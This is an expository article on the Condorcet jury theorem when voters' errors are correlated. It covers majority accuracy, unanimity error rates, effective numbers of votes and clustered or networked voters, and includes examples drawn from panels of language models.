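# The Condorcet jury theorem with correlated voters, and how far unanimous agreement can be trusted

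## What the jury theorem says and what it assumes

Condorcet's jury theorem is a result in probability theory about groups that choose between two answers by majority vote. Suppose each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and voters make their mistakes independently. Then a larger group is more likely than a smaller one to reach the right answer, and the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. The theorem gives mathematical support to the common belief that if nine judges all agree, they are very unlikely to all be wrong.

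The Marquis de Condorcet published the theorem in 1785 in an essay on majority decisions. Swetz and Barnett, in *Mathematical Treasures*, describe his aim as giving people enough assurance that the decisions of juries and electorates are correct. For a jury, the meaning of "correct" is plain. For an election, Condorcet took the correct choice to be the candidate or law that would best serve the common good, so his voters are giving an opinion on a matter of fact, perhaps a very hard one, rather than reporting their tastes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorem was forgotten after his death until Duncan Black rediscovered his work in 1958. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) reports that researchers who study panels of voting language models now overwhelmingly frame the subject in terms of the theorem.

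### The premises, the formula and the proof

The theorem assumes that every voter has the same probability p of giving the correct answer, called the voter's competence, and that p is above one half. It also assumes that voters are independent, so learning that one voter is right does not change the probability that another is right.

The philosopher David Estlund rejected the competence premise, and John Rawls doubted that votes could be independent enough. Competence is easier to defend than it looks. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out in their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems* that a voter who noticed being wrong more often than right could normally become competent by reversing every judgement. Voters have no similar way to make their votes independent.

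Given the premises, majority accuracy (the probability that more than half of the voters are correct) is a matter of counting. For an odd number n of voters, which rules out ties, it is

$$\sum_{h>n/2} \binom{n}{h}\, p^{h}(1-p)^{n-h}$$

The product of powers is the probability that h particular voters are right and the others wrong, and the binomial coefficient is the number of ways to choose which h voters are right. Multiplying the probabilities this way is valid only if the votes are independent.

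Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, considers three voters of competence 2/3. All three are right with probability 8/27, and exactly two are right with probability 12/27. The majority is therefore right with probability 20/27, or 74%, compared with 67% for a single voter.

Adding two voters to an odd-sized group can change the outcome only if the group was split by one vote. The new voters correct a wrong majority of one if both are right, and overturn a right majority of one if both are wrong. For example, when two voters join a single voter and all three have competence 2/3, the probability of correcting a wrong decision is 1/3 × 4/9 = 4/27, and the probability of overturning a right one is 2/3 × 1/9 = 2/27. The probability of a right decision therefore rises by 2/27, from 18/27 to 20/27. For any odd group size, the ratio of these two probabilities is p to 1 − p, where p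 is each voter's competence. Adding two voters therefore makes the group more accurate exactly when p is above one half, and less accurate when p is below it.

The limit has an even shorter proof. By the law of large numbers, the share of correct voters approaches p as the group grows. Since p is above one half, the probability that more than half the voters are correct, which is the majority's accuracy, goes to 1. Mathematicians already knew the law of large numbers in 1785, so *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) identifies Condorcet's new contribution as the other half of the theorem, the steady increase in accuracy with group size.

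The proof uses independence to calculate the variance of the share of correct votes. When votes are independent, one voter's mistake doesn't change the probability of another's, so mistakes average out and the variance, p(1 − p)/n, approaches zero as n grows. Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the probability that a quantity is far from its mean, then caps the probability of a wrong majority at p(1 − p) / [n(p − ½)²]. At p = 0.6 the cap is 24/n, which is below 1% with 2,401 voters, and the true probability is far smaller. A group needs more voters to be as reliable when p is closer to ½. At p = 0.51, a majority of 1,001 voters is right about 74% of the time and a majority of 10,001 about 98%.

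### Growing reliability and infallibility

The theorem has two conclusions, which Dietrich and Spiekermann call the growing-reliability thesis (larger groups are more likely to be right) and the infallibility thesis (huge groups are practically certain to be right). They accept the first as a fair rendering of the "wisdom of crowds". They consider the second wrong in almost all real applications, so wrong that it has misled both supporters and critics of the theorem.

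The two conclusions also fail under different conditions. Growing reliability depends on voters being about equally competent. If an expert of competence 0.9 is joined by two colleagues of competence 0.6, the majority of three is right 79% of the time, which is worse than the expert alone. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that simple majority is the best rule when voters are equally competent and independent and the two answers are equally likely beforehand. Infallibility can hold even when voters differ in competence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is enough that competence is above one half on average. But infallibility fails if the members can all go wrong for the same reason.

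### What agreement is worth

Majority accuracy is the probability, before anyone votes, that the majority will be right. This differs from the probability that a verdict is right given the actual vote, such as 9–0, which List (2004) derives from Bayes's theorem in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*.

Suppose h voters favour an answer and k oppose it. If the answer is right, the probability of that vote is proportional to pʰ(1 − p)ᵏ. If it is wrong, the h supporters are the ones in error, and the probability is proportional to (1 − p)ʰpᵏ, with the same constant. Divide one by the other, and with even prior odds the odds that the majority is right are

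$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{h-k}$$

Under the theorem's premises, only the winning margin affects how likely a verdict is to be correct, because each vote against cancels one vote for. This is Condorcet's own rule. List compares a jury that votes 12–0 with one that votes 507–493. The second verdict is more likely to be correct, even though that jury is almost evenly split, because its margin is 14 and the first jury's is 12. With competence 0.6, the odds in favor of the second verdict are about 292 to 1, compared with 130 to 1 for the first.

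When nine voters of competence 0.7 all agree, the odds that they are right are (0.7/0.3)⁹, or about 2,050 to 1, so they are wrong about once in 2,000 times. This is the panel's unanimity error rate, which is the share of unanimously answered questions on which all the voters are wrong. Before the vote, the chance that the panel's majority will be right is only 90%. A unanimous result should raise confidence in the majority, and a narrow one should lower it. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the example of fourteen advisers of competence 0.7, whose majority is right 94% of the time overall but only 84% of the time when they split 8–6.

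This result depends partly on the even prior odds. Suppose the nine are jurors and the defendant is picked more or less at random, with one chance in a thousand of being guilty. Nine votes for guilt then leave odds of only about two to one in favor of guilt, so roughly a third of such unanimous convictions are mistaken. The error rate across all unanimous verdicts is still one in 2,000, because the errors are concentrated in the rare convictions, while nearly all the verdicts are acquittals and nearly all of those are right.

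Independent voters also agree much less often than people expect. Nine voters who are each right with probability 0.7 are unanimous on about 4% of questions. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that even when each voter is right with probability 0.9, a panel of twenty has at least two members on each side about 61% of the time, although its majority is almost never wrong. So if a panel is unanimous most of the time, either its questions are easy or its members are not independent. We cannot tell which from the votes alone, or whether a unanimous answer is right.

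### Why separate voting is not independent voting

A secret ballot prevents direct dependence between votes, in which voters copy, follow or persuade each other, but it does not guarantee independence. Votes can still depend on common causes, which act on several voters without any contact between them. For example, jurors hear the same witnesses, and scientists trained in one method share its blind spots. When a doctor repeats a virus test on one patient, something in the patient's physiology may distort every result.

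Common causes usually make voters' errors positively correlated. One juror's error is some evidence that the testimony was misleading, and misleading testimony makes the other jurors more likely to be wrong too. The error correlation measures how strongly two voters' errors are related across questions. It is 0 for independent voters and 1 for voters who are wrong on exactly the same questions. It can be negative, but rarely is in practice. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) calculates it by recording a 1 for each question a voter gets wrong and a 0 for each one they get right, then correlating two voters' lists.

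Dietrich and Spiekermann mention room temperature as a common cause, and it is clearly not evidence. Suppose nine judges vote in secret in a building without air conditioning. Each judge is right with probability 0.8 on cool days and 0.6 on hot days, and half the days are hot. On any given day, the judges err independently. Each judge's competence over the year is 0.7, as before, but any two judges are now both wrong in 10% of cases, compared with 9% if their errors were independent over the year. The correlation between their errors is about 0.05.

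These judges are conditionally independent, meaning that they are independent once a specified common cause, here the temperature, is known. They are not independent overall, because someone who doesn't know the temperature can learn something about one judge's accuracy from another's.

Even a correlation of 0.05 lowers majority accuracy from 90% to 86%. It also nearly quadruples the unanimity error rate, from one in 2,000 to about one in 550, because almost all the unanimous mistakes come from the hot days.

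The correct answer can itself affect how competent the judges are, as the weather did. If judges recognise guilt with probability 0.8 and innocence with probability 0.6, and half the defendants are guilty, every figure in the last example stays the same. But the two unanimous verdicts are no longer equally reliable, since nine votes for guilt are wrong about once in 500 times and nine votes for innocence about once in 20,000. The margin rule fails here too, because List shows that when competence differs between the two answers, the size of the minority matters as well as the margin.

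Much of the theorem still holds under conditional independence. The judges are more likely to be right than wrong on both hot and cool days, so a large enough panel would still be right nearly every time. If the heat pushed their accuracy below one half, a larger panel would be more likely to be wrong on every hot day. To make independence believable, one has to hold fixed everything the voters have in common, including misleading evidence and confusing wording. The more one holds fixed, the harder it is to believe that voters are more likely to be right than wrong in every case. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this the fundamental tension between independence and competence, and it is the main reason they give up the claim that very large groups are infallible.

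Real panels can be much less independent than the judges in the heat. Kohli had nine language models from seven model families assign one of three labels to each of 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models were unanimous on 319 pairs, and on about one in eleven of those, their answer differed from that of the majority of 100 human annotators.

### Two quantities that can come apart

Majority accuracy and the unanimity error rate both matter for each kind of dependence discussed below. Under the theorem's premises, both improve as voters join, so considering either one would be enough. When voters are correlated, majority accuracy can improve while unanimous verdicts become less trustworthy.

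A small example proves this. Three voters answer 72 questions. On eight, all three always give the same wrong answer. On the other 64, each voter is independently right with probability 3/4. Each voter's competence over the whole set is 48/72, or 2/3, the same as for the three independent voters at the start. On average, the majority is right on 54 questions, or 75%, slightly better than the independent voters' 74%. But the three agree on an average of 36 questions and are wrong on nine of those, including the eight they always get wrong. When unanimous, they are wrong 25% of the time, compared with 11% for the independent voters.

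Enlarging the panel to nine voters of the same kind raises majority accuracy to about 85%. It also raises the unanimity error rate to about 62%, because nine voters seldom all get an ordinary question right but always agree on the wrong answer to a trap. When the voters disagree, the majority is right about 95% of the time.

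## A panel whose members are all equally correlated

The judges in the overheated building had one competence on cool days and another on hot days. The usual model of correlated voting replaces the two kinds of day with any number of kinds of question. Each question has a question-level competence q, and each voter independently has probability q of answering it correctly. An easy question has a q near 1, while a misleading question, which a voter is more likely to get wrong than right, has a q below one half. Like the temperature, q is a common cause, so the voters are conditionally independent given q but not independent overall.

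A voter's overall competence is p = E[q], where E[ ] means the average over all questions.

### Why interchangeable voters fit the model

Krishna Ladha showed in 1993 that the independence of voters once q is fixed follows from a much weaker assumption, that the voters are interchangeable. This means that the probability of a pattern of right and wrong votes depends on how many voters are right and not on which ones. For example, the probability that only voters 1 and 3 are right equals the probability that only voters 2 and 5 are right. If one could go on adding interchangeable voters forever, a theorem that Bruno de Finetti published in 1937 implies that there is a quantity q, varying from question to question, such that once q is fixed, all the voters vote independently with probability q of being right.

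Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, interpret q as the share of voters who would answer the question correctly if the panel grew without limit. They also note that the voters can differ, as long as an observer has no information with which to tell them apart.

The assumption of equal correlation fits especially well when the "voters" are repeated answers from one language model to the same question. Each answer is a fresh draw from the same program, so the answers differ only by chance. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) analyses this case.

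Requiring an endless supply of voters rules out some panels of interchangeable voters. Suppose that on every question exactly two of three voters are right, and each of the three is the odd one out equally often. These voters are interchangeable, each has competence 2/3, and their majority is always right. But the correlation between their errors is −1/2, and no distribution of q can produce a negative correlation, as the first formula below shows. Nor could a fourth voter be added with the same correlation, because the correlation among n equally correlated voters cannot be lower than −1/(n − 1). This lower bound approaches zero as the panel grows.

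The theorem still holds when voters are negatively correlated. Peleg and Zamir (2008) prove in *Condorcet Jury Theorem* that the majority of a very large panel is practically certain to be right if the covariances between voters add up to zero or less and average competence stays above one half by some fixed amount.

### Three formulas

Two voters are both right on a question with probability q², so over all questions they are both right with probability E[q²]. If they were independent overall, that probability would be p². The difference, E[q²] − p², is the covariance of their votes, and it is also the definition of the variance of q. Dividing it by the variance of a single vote gives the error correlation:

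$$r=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{p(1-p)}$$

Because a variance cannot be negative, r cannot be negative either. For the judges in the heat, q is 0.8 or 0.6 with equal chance. Its variance is 0.01, and dividing that by 0.21 gives the correlation of about 0.05 found earlier.

The second formula gives the accuracy of a very large majority. On any one question the voters are independent with competence q, so a very large majority is right if q is above one half, wrong if q is below it, and right half the time if q is exactly one half. Averaged over questions, the limit is

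$$\Pr\left(q>\tfrac12\right)+\tfrac12\Pr\left(q=\tfrac12\right)$$

Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of a government that asks economic advisers whether a recession is coming. Suppose 80% of such problems are easy for the advisers, meaning that q is above one half, and 20% are misleading. As the government adds advisers, the majority's accuracy approaches 80%, whether q is 0.51 or 0.99 on the easy problems.

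For unanimity, all n voters are right on a question with probability qⁿ and all wrong with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The unanimity error rate is therefore

$$\frac{E[(1-q)^n]}{E[q^n]+E[(1-q)^n]}$$

In a large panel, these two quantities depend on different questions. The majority is wrong wherever q is below one half, even slightly below, but the panel is hardly ever unanimous when q is near one half. It is unanimous mainly where q is close to 0 or 1, so the error rate of unanimous verdicts depends on how many questions nearly everybody gets wrong, compared with how many nearly everybody gets right.

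### Nine voters with correlation 0.2

Getting numbers from the formulas requires choosing a distribution for q. The common choice is the beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose density is proportional to qᵃ⁻¹(1 − q)ᵇ⁻¹. Its mean is a/(a + b), and the correlation it produces between voters is 1/(a + b + 1). The number of correct votes then has a beta-binomial distribution.

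This choice is mostly a matter of convenience, but *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2025) describes a process that leads to it. In the model, some people never change their minds, with *a* of them fixed on the right answer and *b* on the wrong one. Everyone else repeatedly copies the current opinion of a randomly chosen person. In the long run, the number of correct opinions among the copiers is beta-binomial. With seven people fixed on the right answer and three on the wrong one, each copier has competence 0.7, the correlation is 1/11, and the majority of a huge crowd of copiers is right 91% of the time. Braha and de Aguiar prove that the majority of a huge crowd is more accurate than a single copier whenever *a* is larger than *b*. If the people with fixed opinions are very numerous, the copiers mostly copy them rather than one another, and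 Condorcet's original result returns.

Now take competence 0.7 and correlation 0.2, which means a = 2.8 and b = 1.2. For the beta distribution the averages in the unanimity formula are simple products:

$$E[q^n]=\prod_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{a+i}{a+b+i},\qquad E[(1-q)^n]=\prod_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{b+i}{a+b+i}$$

For nine voters, the probabilities of a unanimous right answer and a unanimous wrong answer are 0.1833 and 0.0078. The panel is therefore unanimous on about 19% of questions, and 0.0078/0.1911, or 4.1%, of its unanimous verdicts are wrong, compared with 0.05% for nine independent voters of the same competence. Correlation makes unanimous right answers about four and a half times as frequent and unanimous wrong answers about 400 times as frequent.

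| Voters | Majority accuracy | Majority accuracy if independent | Share of questions with a unanimous vote | Unanimity error rate | Unanimity error rate if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74.5% | 78.4% | 50% | 14% | 7% |
| 9 | 78.4% | 90.1% | 19% | 4.1% | 0.05% |
| 25 | 80.4% | 98.3% | 7% | 1.0% | under one in a billion |
| 101 | 81.4% | over 99.9% | 1.4% | 0.11% | effectively zero |

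As the panel grows, the values in the majority column approach 81.8%, the probability that q exceeds one half. A panel of nine is within 3.5 percentage points of that limit, and a panel of about 37 is within one point.

The unanimity error rate does go to zero, but slowly. Dividing one product by the other shows that, as n grows, the odds that a unanimous verdict is wrong become proportional to 1/nᵃ⁻ᵇ. In this example a − b is 1.6, so doubling a large panel divides the odds of error by about three. Under independence, each additional voter divides them by 7/3. It would take about 170 unanimous correlated voters to give as much assurance as nine unanimous independent ones, and a correlated panel of 170 would be unanimous on fewer than one question in a hundred.

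The power law comes from the beta distribution, which puts some questions arbitrarily close to q = 0. For the judges in the heat, whose q never falls below 0.6, the error rate still falls exponentially. If there are questions that everybody always gets wrong, the error rate may not fall to zero at all. Anyone relying on unanimity therefore needs to know about the questions with the lowest q, which are the hardest to learn about from a sample.

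Correlation also breaks the rule that only the winning margin matters. Sasahara and colleagues note that the rule requires p to be fixed, and in this model the voters' competence varies with the question. Under Condorcet's premises, a vote of 507 to 493 was more trustworthy than one of 12 to 0. With the beta distribution above and even prior odds, the odds that the verdict is right are 35 to 1 for the 12–0 vote and 1.05 to 1 for the 507–493 vote. A near-even split in a panel of a thousand is strong evidence that q is close to one half on this question, and when q is close to one half, the votes provide almost no evidence about the answer.

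### The effective number of votes

People who work with correlated votes often summarise a panel in one figure, the number of independent votes that would be equally informative. The usual definition goes through the variance of the share of correct votes. Peleg and Zamir write that variance as the sum of all the individual variances and all the pairwise covariances, divided by n². With n voters there are n variances of p(1 − p) and n(n − 1) covariances of r·p(1 − p), so the variance of the share is

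$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)r\bigr]$$

For independent voters it would be p(1 − p)/n. Setting the two equal shows that the panel's share of correct votes varies as much as that of a smaller, independent panel with

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

members. This is the effective number of votes. Nine voters with correlation 0.2 have an effective number of 9/2.6, or about 3.5. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, which is 5 at this correlation, and it can never pass that ceiling unless the correlation itself fades as the group grows. The variance of the share stops shrinking at Var(q), so the proof of Condorcet's theorem by Chebyshev's inequality no longer goes through.

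The effective number of votes measures how much the average vote varies, but it does not determine how often that average falls on the wrong side of one half. In the beta-binomial example with r = 0.2, the majority of a large panel is roughly as accurate as the majority of five independent voters. Its accuracy tends to 81.8%, compared with 83.7% for the five. The judges in the heat have a ceiling of 21 effective votes, yet a large enough panel of them is almost never wrong.

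The effective number of votes is no better as a guide to how far a unanimous verdict can be trusted. The 101 voters in the table have 4.8 effective votes, but they are wrong in 0.11% of their unanimous verdicts, compared with 1.4% for five independent voters.

Panels with the same competence and the same correlation can differ in majority accuracy. Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, works out the exact limits. At competence 0.7 and correlation 0.2, majority accuracy can be anywhere from 72.0% to 78.7% for three voters, and from about 49% to 100% for a very large panel. The first and last rows of the table below are the distributions of q that give the lowest and highest accuracy for three voters. All four rows have competence 0.7, correlation 0.2 and, with nine voters, 3.5 effective votes.

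| How q varies across questions | Majority of 3 | Majority of 9 | Very large majority | Unanimity error rate, 9 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 on 68% of questions, 1 on 32% | 72.0% | 75.8% | 100% | 0.13% |
| 0.49 on 49%, 0.9 on 51% | 73.4% | 74.4% | 51% | 0.6% |
| Beta distribution | 74.5% | 78.4% | 82% | 4.1% |
| 0 on 8%, 0.76 on 92% | 78.7% | 88.3% | 92% | 50% |

The panel with the most accurate majority vote among nine members has by far the least trustworthy unanimous verdicts. Half of them are wrong, because 8% of its questions are traps like those in the earlier 72-question example. The panel in the first row has the least accurate majority vote among three members, but its accuracy would approach 100% as members were added. Knowing the correlation narrows down the accuracy of a small panel, but it barely narrows down the accuracy of a large one or the reliability of unanimous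 verdicts at any size.

Liu shows that, for p above one half, three voters are guaranteed to be more accurate than one, whatever the distribution of q, if and only if r is below 1 − 1/(2p). At competence 0.7, this threshold is 2/7 (about 0.29). One can check the condition by collecting two votes on each of a set of questions with known answers and seeing whether pairs with exactly one right vote are more than twice as common as pairs with two wrong votes. If r is above the threshold, q must be below one half on some questions, so enlarging the panel cannot make the majority infallible.

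All of these results depend on the voters being equally correlated. Peleg and Zamir construct groups in which the average covariance does not approach zero as the group grows, but the majority is always right. Each group combines a correlated minority with a majority of voters who never err. The average correlation alone would not distinguish such a group from one whose voters are interchangeable.

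### When correlation hurts and when it makes no difference

Ladha's article appeared in the journal *Social Choice and Welfare* next to another on the same problem, Berg (1993), in *Condorcet's jury theorem, dependency among jurors*. Ladha's conclusion was hopeful. If the distribution of q is a beta distribution with mean above one half, or is symmetric with a single peak above one half, or lies entirely above one half, then the majority is more accurate than a single voter. (Dietrich and Spiekermann add a small correction: if the voters are always right, the majority can only equal them.)

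Sven Berg is more cautious in a later paper, *Condorcet's Jury Theorem and the reliability of majority voting* (1996). Berg uses a model that isolates the effect of dependence between pairs of voters, and finds that when this dependence is fairly strong, a larger panel is not always better. Berg also uses a beta-binomial case to show that a very large group can remain fallible even when its members benefit from working as a group.

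The pairwise effect is easy to reproduce. Suppose voters depend on each other in pairs, with no additional dependence among three or more. The majority of three is then right with probability

$$p+p(1-p)(2p-1)(1-3r)$$

so three voters beat one only if r is below 1/3. With competence 0.7 and correlation 0.2, three voters reach 73.4%, five reach 73.1%, seven 71.8% and nine 70.5%. The beta-binomial panel has the same competence and the same correlation, and it improves at every one of those steps. This example is somewhat artificial, since at this correlation the model breaks down beyond eleven voters, where some of its probabilities turn negative. But it is a warning against quoting a correlation and assuming that the effect of panel size follows from it.

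Serguei Kaniovski studied juries whose members all have the same competence and the same pairwise correlation. He found that enlarging a positively correlated jury can be harmful up to a certain size and beneficial beyond it. He also proved, in *An invariance result for homogeneous juries with correlated votes* (2009), that for juries of any size there are distributions of votes for which the correlation has no effect on majority accuracy.

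Liu's analysis suggests why this can happen. The majority's chance of being right on a question with q = 0.8 equals its chance of being wrong on a question with q = 0.2, so its accuracy across the two averages 50% at every panel size. Its accuracy on a question with q = 0.5 is also 50%. Replacing the pair with two questions with q = 0.5 therefore changes the correlation but not the majority's accuracy.

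A panel with q = 1 on 40% of questions and q = 0.5 on the other 60% has a competence of 0.7 and a correlation of 0.29. Suppose a second panel differs only in that the questions with q = 0.5 are replaced by equal numbers of questions that everybody gets right and questions that everybody gets wrong. Its competence is still 0.7, but its correlation is 1 because the voters are always right or wrong together. In both panels the majority is right 70% of the time, whatever the number of voters, so measuring majority accuracy alone cannot distinguish them. With nine voters, however, unanimous verdicts are wrong 0.3% of the time in the first panel and 30% of the time in the second.

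### When an added voter stops helping

Adding one voter to an odd-sized panel never changes majority accuracy in this model, if a coin toss decides ties. Voters matter in pairs. By the same reasoning as in the independent case, two voters who join a panel of n change its majority's accuracy on a question with question-level competence q by

$$\binom{n}{(n+1)/2}\,[q(1-q)]^{(n+1)/2}\,(2q-1)$$

The last factor is positive when q is above one half and negative on misleading questions, so the new pair helps in the first case and hurts in the second. It helps overall if the average of this expression over all questions is positive.

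The middle factor is a power of q(1 − q), which is largest at q = ½, and the power rises as the panel grows, so the factor becomes more concentrated around ½. A modest panel already gets nearly all the clear questions right (or wrong), and later voters mainly affect the questions where q is near ½. Adding the first few voters may therefore help if most clear questions have a high q, while adding more may do harm if the close questions are slightly misleading, with q just below ½.

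Dietrich and Spiekermann give an example in which q is 0.99 on half the questions and 0.49 on the other half, which are slightly misleading. Each voter's competence is 0.74, and a small panel's majority is right about three quarters of the time. A very large panel is right only half the time, because it gets all the misleading questions wrong.

In one of Liu's examples, q is 0.9 on 70% of questions and 0.4 on the other 30%. A single voter is right 75% of the time and a majority of five 78.9%. Adding more voters lowers accuracy towards 70%, and with 23 voters it drops just below that of a single voter. Liu cites Chen and colleagues (2024), who saw the same rise and fall when they took majority votes over GPT-3.5's repeated answers to multiple-choice physics questions.

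In the same example, unanimous verdicts become more trustworthy as the panel grows, while the majority gets worse. The unanimity error rate is 5.3% with five voters, 1.1% with nine and about one in 59,000 with 25. This is the reverse of the earlier trap-question case, where the majority improved and unanimity deteriorated.

Accuracy can also fall and then rise as voters join, as Kaniovski described. Let q be 0.2 on 5/24 of the questions, 0.6 on another 5/24 and 1 on the rest. Majority accuracy falls from 75% with one voter to 73.8% with five, then rises, passes 75% at seventeen voters and tends to 79.2%. Someone who tested only panels of one, three and five voters would have had reason to give up on larger ones. Liu proves that accuracy can change direction infinitely often as voters join, and that knowing the accuracy at any finite set of panel sizes is not enough to determine the limit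 without further assumptions about q.

Dietrich and Spiekermann give a condition that rules out such reversals. Suppose that for every distance x, questions with q = ½ + x are at least as common as questions with q = ½ − x. Then an equally clear easy question offsets each misleading one, and adding two voters never lowers majority accuracy. The condition covers all three of Ladha's cases, including any beta distribution with a mean above one half. It still allows many misleading questions, so majority accuracy may approach a limit well below certainty. The gains also shrink as the panel grows. In the beta-binomial example, going from one voter to three adds 4.5 percentage points, going from nine to eleven adds 0.5, and going from 25 to 27 adds 0.1. Whether the condition holds for a real panel is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the questions just above and just below one half,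 which are difficult to tell apart.

The test is simpler for a unanimous panel. Another agreeing vote makes the verdict more trustworthy if a voter is more likely to join a unanimous right answer than a unanimous wrong one. In the beta-binomial example, a tenth agreeing vote multiplies the odds of error by (b + 9)/(a + 9), or 0.86, whereas an independent vote would multiply them by 0.43. The hundred-and-first agreeing vote multiplies them by 0.98. On a panel with trap questions, the factor can exceed 1, and each further agreeing vote then makes the verdict less trustworthy.

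## Large groups in which influence stays local

When every pair of voters is equally correlated, the average correlation stays the same however many voters join, but in most large groups some pairs are much more correlated than others. A voter in a city of a million talks with perhaps a hundred people, and a stranger across town may share almost none of that voter's mistakes. As such a group grows, nearly all the new pairs are strangers, so the average correlation falls towards zero. Condorcet's conclusion about very large groups can then still hold, even if every voter is strongly correlated with somebody.

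### The argument from variance

Let p̄ be the average competence of n voters, and suppose it is above one half. Let V be the variance, across questions, of the share of voters who are right. The majority can be wrong only if this share is at least p̄ − ½ below its mean, so by Chebyshev's inequality

$$\Pr(\text{wrong majority})\le\frac{V}{(\bar p-\frac12)^2}$$

For voters who depend on each other in any way at all,

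$$V=\frac{\bar v}{n}+\frac{n-1}{n}\,\bar c$$

where v̄ is the average variance of a single vote and c̄ is the average covariance over all pairs of voters. A single vote has a variance of at most ¼, so the first term vanishes as n grows. If c̄ also goes to zero and p̄ stays above one half by some fixed amount, the chance of a wrong majority goes to zero.

Krishna Ladha obtained a result of this kind in 1992, in an article on free speech and correlated votes. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, extends it to a wide class of voting rules, including plurality votes among several options and averages of numerical estimates. Since nobody knows the exact correlations in a real society, Pivato considers a whole family of possible groups of each size. For a majority vote between two answers, the conditions are:

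- Whichever answer is true, every voter's competence exceeds one half by at least some fixed amount.
- The average variance of a vote, divided by the number of voters, goes to zero. Votes between two answers always meet this condition.
- The largest average covariance that any group of size n in the family can have goes to zero as n grows.

Peleg and Zamir use weaker conditions. They require p̄ to be above one half in every group beyond some size, and V/(p̄ − ½)² to go to zero. Average competence can therefore fall towards one half, as long as V shrinks faster than (p̄ − ½)². If the covariances add up to zero or less, √n(p̄ − ½) only has to grow without limit. For example, average competence could fall from 0.6 with 10,000 voters to 0.51 with 100 million, and Chebyshev's upper bound on the probability of a wrong majority would still fall from 0.24% to 0.0025%. This matters because people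 in a large electorate may not bother to inform themselves if they expect the group to be right without them, a danger that Pivato also raises.

### Clusters of ten

Suppose voters of competence 0.7 belong to clusters of ten, such as households or small offices. On any question, each cluster has an even chance of settling on a common answer, which is right with probability 0.7. Otherwise its members vote independently. The correlation between two voters' errors is then 0.5 within a cluster and zero across clusters.

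Each voter has a correlation of 0.5 with nine others and zero with the rest, whatever the size of the group. With 100 voters, the average correlation over all pairs is 9 × 0.5/99, or 0.045. With 10,000 voters, it is 0.00045. The effective number of votes rises from 18 to about 1,800.

In a contrasting group, a false rumour reaches every voter on one question in ten and lowers each voter's chance of being right to 0.4. Their chance is 0.733 on the other questions, which keeps overall competence at 0.7. The correlation between any two voters is 0.048, almost the same as the average correlation among the 100 clustered voters.

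| Group | Voters | Average correlation | Chebyshev's cap on wrong majorities | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters of ten | 100 | 0.045 | 29% | about 96% |
| Clusters of ten | 10,000 | 0.00045 | 0.3% | practically 100% |
| One rumour for all | 100 | 0.048 | 30% | 90.2% |
| One rumour for all | 10,000 | 0.048 | 25% | 90.0% |

Adding 9,900 voters nearly eliminates errors in the clustered group but does not reduce them in the other group, because the rumour misleads the added voters too. This difference cannot be predicted from the average correlation among 100 voters alone.

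The outcome would be the same even if votes within each cluster were much more strongly correlated. If all ten members of each cluster always voted alike, 10,000 voters would still amount to 1,000 independent votes. Clusters can even grow with the group, as long as each one's share of the group shrinks toward zero.

### Couples

The smallest cluster is a couple. Althöfer and Thiele (2016), in *A Condorcet jury theorem for couples*, consider a jury of N couples who vote independently of one another. Partners' votes are correlated, and both partners are equally competent. Competence may differ between couples, but every voter is more likely than not to be right. They prove that the jury's majority vote is at least as accurate as a majority vote of N independent voters. This bound is tight, since partners who always vote alike attain it. Couples with negative correlation can do much better than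 the same number of independent voters. Thiele (2017), in *A note on the Condorcet jury theorem for couples*, shows that the results still hold when partners differ in competence.

Suppose five couples vote, each voter has competence 0.7, and a coin toss settles ties. If partners always agree, the majority is right 84% of the time, the same as for five independent voters. Ten independent voters reach 90%. If partners are never both wrong, they are both right on 40% of questions and split on the other 60%. The majority can fail only if all five couples split and the coin toss picks the wrong answer, so it is right 96% of the time. The reliability of unanimous verdicts follows the same order. They are wrong 1.4% of the time when partners always agree, about once in 4,800 times when all ten voters are independent, and never when partners cannot both be wrong.

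The lower bound holds only for couples, because a cluster of three, unlike a couple, can do worse than one of its own members. Suppose all three voters are right on 55% of questions, and exactly one of them is right on the other 45%, each equally often. Each voter has competence 0.7, but their majority is right only 55% of the time.

### Social networks and deliberation

Pivato applies the covariance condition to social networks. In the simplest version, two people's errors are correlated only if the two are linked, for instance as friends or colleagues. The condition then holds if the average number of links per person, divided by the size of the group, goes to zero as the group grows, because each linked pair has a covariance of at most ¼ and linked pairs become a vanishing share of all pairs. In a city of a million voters with an average of 150 links each, V is at most 0.000038. With competence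 0.55, the majority is then wrong at most 1.5% of the time, however strong the correlation between linked people. With competence 0.51, the bound rises to 38%, which is much less useful.

The network may contain some very well-connected people. In many social networks, the share of people with k links is roughly proportional to 1/kᵅ. The average number of links stays finite if α is above 2, as it typically is. A network in which any two people have the same fixed chance of being linked fails the condition, because everyone's number of links grows in proportion to the group's size.

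The average number of links can be misleading. If everybody follows one broadcaster, the average rises by only about two links per person, but the followers' errors become correlated even though the followers are not linked to each other, so the simple version no longer applies. In the power-law networks that Pivato considers, well-connected people do no harm because even the largest audience becomes a vanishing share of the group as the group grows.

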